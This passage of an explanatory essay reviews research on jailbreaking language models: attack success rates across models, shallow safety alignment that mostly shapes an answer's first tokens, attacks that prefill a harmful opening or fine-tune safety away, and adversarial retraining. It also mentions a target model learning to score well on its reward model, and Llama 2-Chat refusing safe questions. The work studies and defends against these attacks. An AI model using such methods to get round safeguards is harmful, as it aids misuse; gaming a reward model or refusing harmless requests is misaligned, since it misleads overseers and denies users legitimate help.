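Text that an algorithm had optimized on other models also succeeded, on 22% of the tasks for GPT-4, 12% for Claude 1 and 22% for Llama 2-Chat 70B. When the algorithm optimized the text directly on Llama 2-Chat, it succeeded on 38%.

Among the open models, the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat had the lowest average success rates across all attacks. Mistral 7B, which had no specific safety training, complied with human-written jailbreaks more than 20 times as often as Llama 2-Chat 70B. Meta's training clearly helped against attacks that Meta did not write. But all the tasks were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score, and Llama 2-Chat also refused many of the safe questions in XSTest.

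The low rates for Claude are harder to interpret. Anthropic's interface included filters that Mazeika and colleagues could not turn off, so the rates reflect the filters and the model together.

Mazeika and colleagues tested two versions of each OpenAI model, which had no such filters as far as they knew. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 11% to 3%. The success rates of the three methods that used a language model to write attacks changed less. Two fell by six or seven percentage points, and the third rose from 55% to 59%.

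Human-written jailbreaks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 Turbo, falling from 25% to 3%, while plain harmful requests succeeded more often, rising from 21% to 33%. In November, a harmful request was therefore much less likely to get an answer inside a well-known jailbreak than on its own. The model had probably learned to recognize the jailbreaks, which doesn't require recognizing what is wrong with the request.

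Mazeika and colleagues also contradict Ganguli and colleagues' claim that larger RLHF models are harder to attack. Within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no relationship between size and robustness. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that training methods and data matter much more than size. On copyright tasks, however, the largest models were more likely to comply, perhaps because small models could not recite the texts.

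### An answer's first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a later explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of a possible harmful answer nearly as likely as before. They call this shallow safety alignment.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

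P(whole answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose an untrained model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is 0.4. Training could reduce the first number to 0.001 without changing the second. The probability of the whole answer would then be 0.0008, which is 500 times lower, and the model would look very safe in an ordinary test. But if anything got it to start the answer, it would still finish 80% of the time.

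Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to small versions of Llama 2-Chat and Gemma, a Google model. Both assistants began about 96% of their answers with one of a few stock refusals, such as "I cannot". The researchers then took versions of the two models that had no safety training and made their answers begin with a refusal too. Depending on the wording of the refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Text on the internet that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to provide the thing refused, so a model without safety training has already learned to continue refusing.

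This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that training leads models to use it. Evidence on that question comes from comparing the trained and untrained models' predictions at each point in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2-Chat went on to produce harmful text 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%.

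Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper. Human-written demonstrations don't begin with a harmful paragraph and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers the assistant produces. Once the assistant nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written there.

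Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to keep it useful. They tested it on three kinds of attack:

| Attack on Llama 2-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of a harmful answer | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% |
| Automatically optimized text | 37% and 66% (two test sets) | 18% and 19% |
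| Sampling many answers with varied settings | 55% and 84% (two test sets) | 11% and 1% |

Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training examples did not include optimized text or varied settings, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of attack. However, all three attacks rely on getting past the opening of the response. If a model doesn't recognize a harmful question in Welsh, it won't start to refuse, and training it to switch to a refusal partway through may not help. Shallow alignment and Wei's mismatched generalization are therefore separate weaknesses, and a model can have both.

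Shallow training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates, and the model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most. This supports Mowshowitz's objection to releasing Llama 2-Chat's weights, since anyone with a copy can retrain it this way. Limiting how much those predictions could change kept the rate below 5%, but that protects only models the developer still controls.

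*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this pattern to a training signal that is strong for early tokens and fades later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) emphasizes a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, which it suggests also creates weaknesses beyond the opening. The depth can change with training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as the standard method, including well past the opening.

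Safety behavior may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one group that traced it to 50 attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) in Llama models, and another that found over 90% of the causal effect in as few as 5% of neurons. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence is limited to selected models and settings and does not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter. Qi's results come from two families of small models, so they are better evidence about Llama 2-Chat than about GPT-4 or Claude.

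### Repeated attack and retraining

If assistants fail because they have not seen an attack, developers could keep generating attacks and training on them. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with an algorithm that kept optimizing its attacks as the model learned to resist them. They started from Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr, a version of the same model trained only to be helpful:

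| Attack | Zephyr | Model trained against the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically optimized text, as in training | 70% | 6% |
| Plain requests | 66% | 14% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66% | 14% |
| Attacks revised by a language model, first method | 59% | 48% |
| Attacks revised by a language model, second method | 67% | 61% |

Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had not reported this kind of test, with some attacks used in training and others only in the evaluation, for their assistants. The benefit carried over well to plain requests and human-written jailbreaks, but hardly at all to attacks that another model revised. Training on one kind of attack can evidently protect against others, but the developer can't assume which ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model may need to train on several dissimilar attacks. The trained model scored 6.0 on a test of general ability,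 compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own assistant.

Meta researchers used a language model as the attacker. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, began with about 2,400 human-written attacks, sorted by the same topics and styles as those for Llama 2-Chat. They kept some for testing and trained one model to write similar attacks on another. In each round, two reward models scored the target's answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the attacks that had worked, and the target trained on its own best answers. After each round, the safety reward model measured the target's violation rate:

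| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's human-written attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's published attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker model's latest attacks | n/a | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

At first, the attacker's success rate rose slightly, in the second round, even though the target improved on both fixed tests. The fixed tests alone would therefore have made the target look safer than it was.

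The improvement was smaller when people judged the answers. On Meta's attacks, the violation rate fell by a little over half according to human raters, from 17.2% to 8.0%, and by 85% according to the reward model. The reward model flagged more violations than the human raters before training and fewer afterwards. The same reward model had chosen the training answers, so the target model had probably learned to write answers that scored well on it but that people did not always find acceptable.

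Meta's researchers tested their model on attacks that crowdworkers had written for Anthropic, and they treated these attacks as unfamiliar data. But the crowdworkers had written them as messages to a chatbot, much as Meta's annotators had written theirs, so the test does not show how the model would handle a new kind of attack. It also covered only single messages.

After four rounds, the model still had a higher violation rate than Llama 2-Chat, for which human raters found violations on 4.2% of Meta's attacks. Progress slowed in the last round because, as the attacker's success rate approached 10%, most of the target's answers were already acceptable, leaving few failures to learn from. Ge and colleagues thought further improvement would require attacks from outside the loop, either from people or from other automated methods.

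When Ge and colleagues instead used automatically optimized text in the loop, it was very effective in the first round but then faded, because the target model could easily recognize the odd-looking text. Training on it did little to improve resistance to Meta's human-written attacks. Mazeika and colleagues had found that training on similar text greatly improved resistance to human-written jailbreaks. The results may differ because their algorithm kept updating its attacks during training, whereas Ge and colleagues, in one version of their test, reused text optimized on other models.

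### Harder to break, at least for casual users

Developers can reasonably reply that the existence of a working attack is a poor measure of everyday safety. Most people who type a harmful request don't know 28 attack techniques. GPT-4 and Claude refused nearly all the plain requests from Wei and colleagues, and human-written jailbreaks copied into Llama 2-Chat 70B worked about 2% of the time. Training that stops impulsive or unskilled users prevents some harm even if it doesn't stop experts.

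The effort needed to find failures has also risen. Redwood's contractors took twice as long, and Meta's red-teamers found fewer violations per hour. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

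The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and finding one had become slower only for certain models and kinds of request. Its tests cover all of a developer's safeguards together, which can include separate filters, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from training the assistant on attacks. Anthropic's experiments with classifiers suggest that filters can account for most of it.

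The effort needed to find a jailbreak also protects a model less when people can share what they find. One skilled person may need hours to discover a jailbreak, but others can copy it in seconds until the developer responds. The research organization FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past that model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

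Other current assistants do much better. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test of how much it costs to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 for an even chance of getting help from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon.

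A model can have a low rate of harmful responses because it refuses too many requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched in December, therefore measures both whether a model answers harmless requests and whether its refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.
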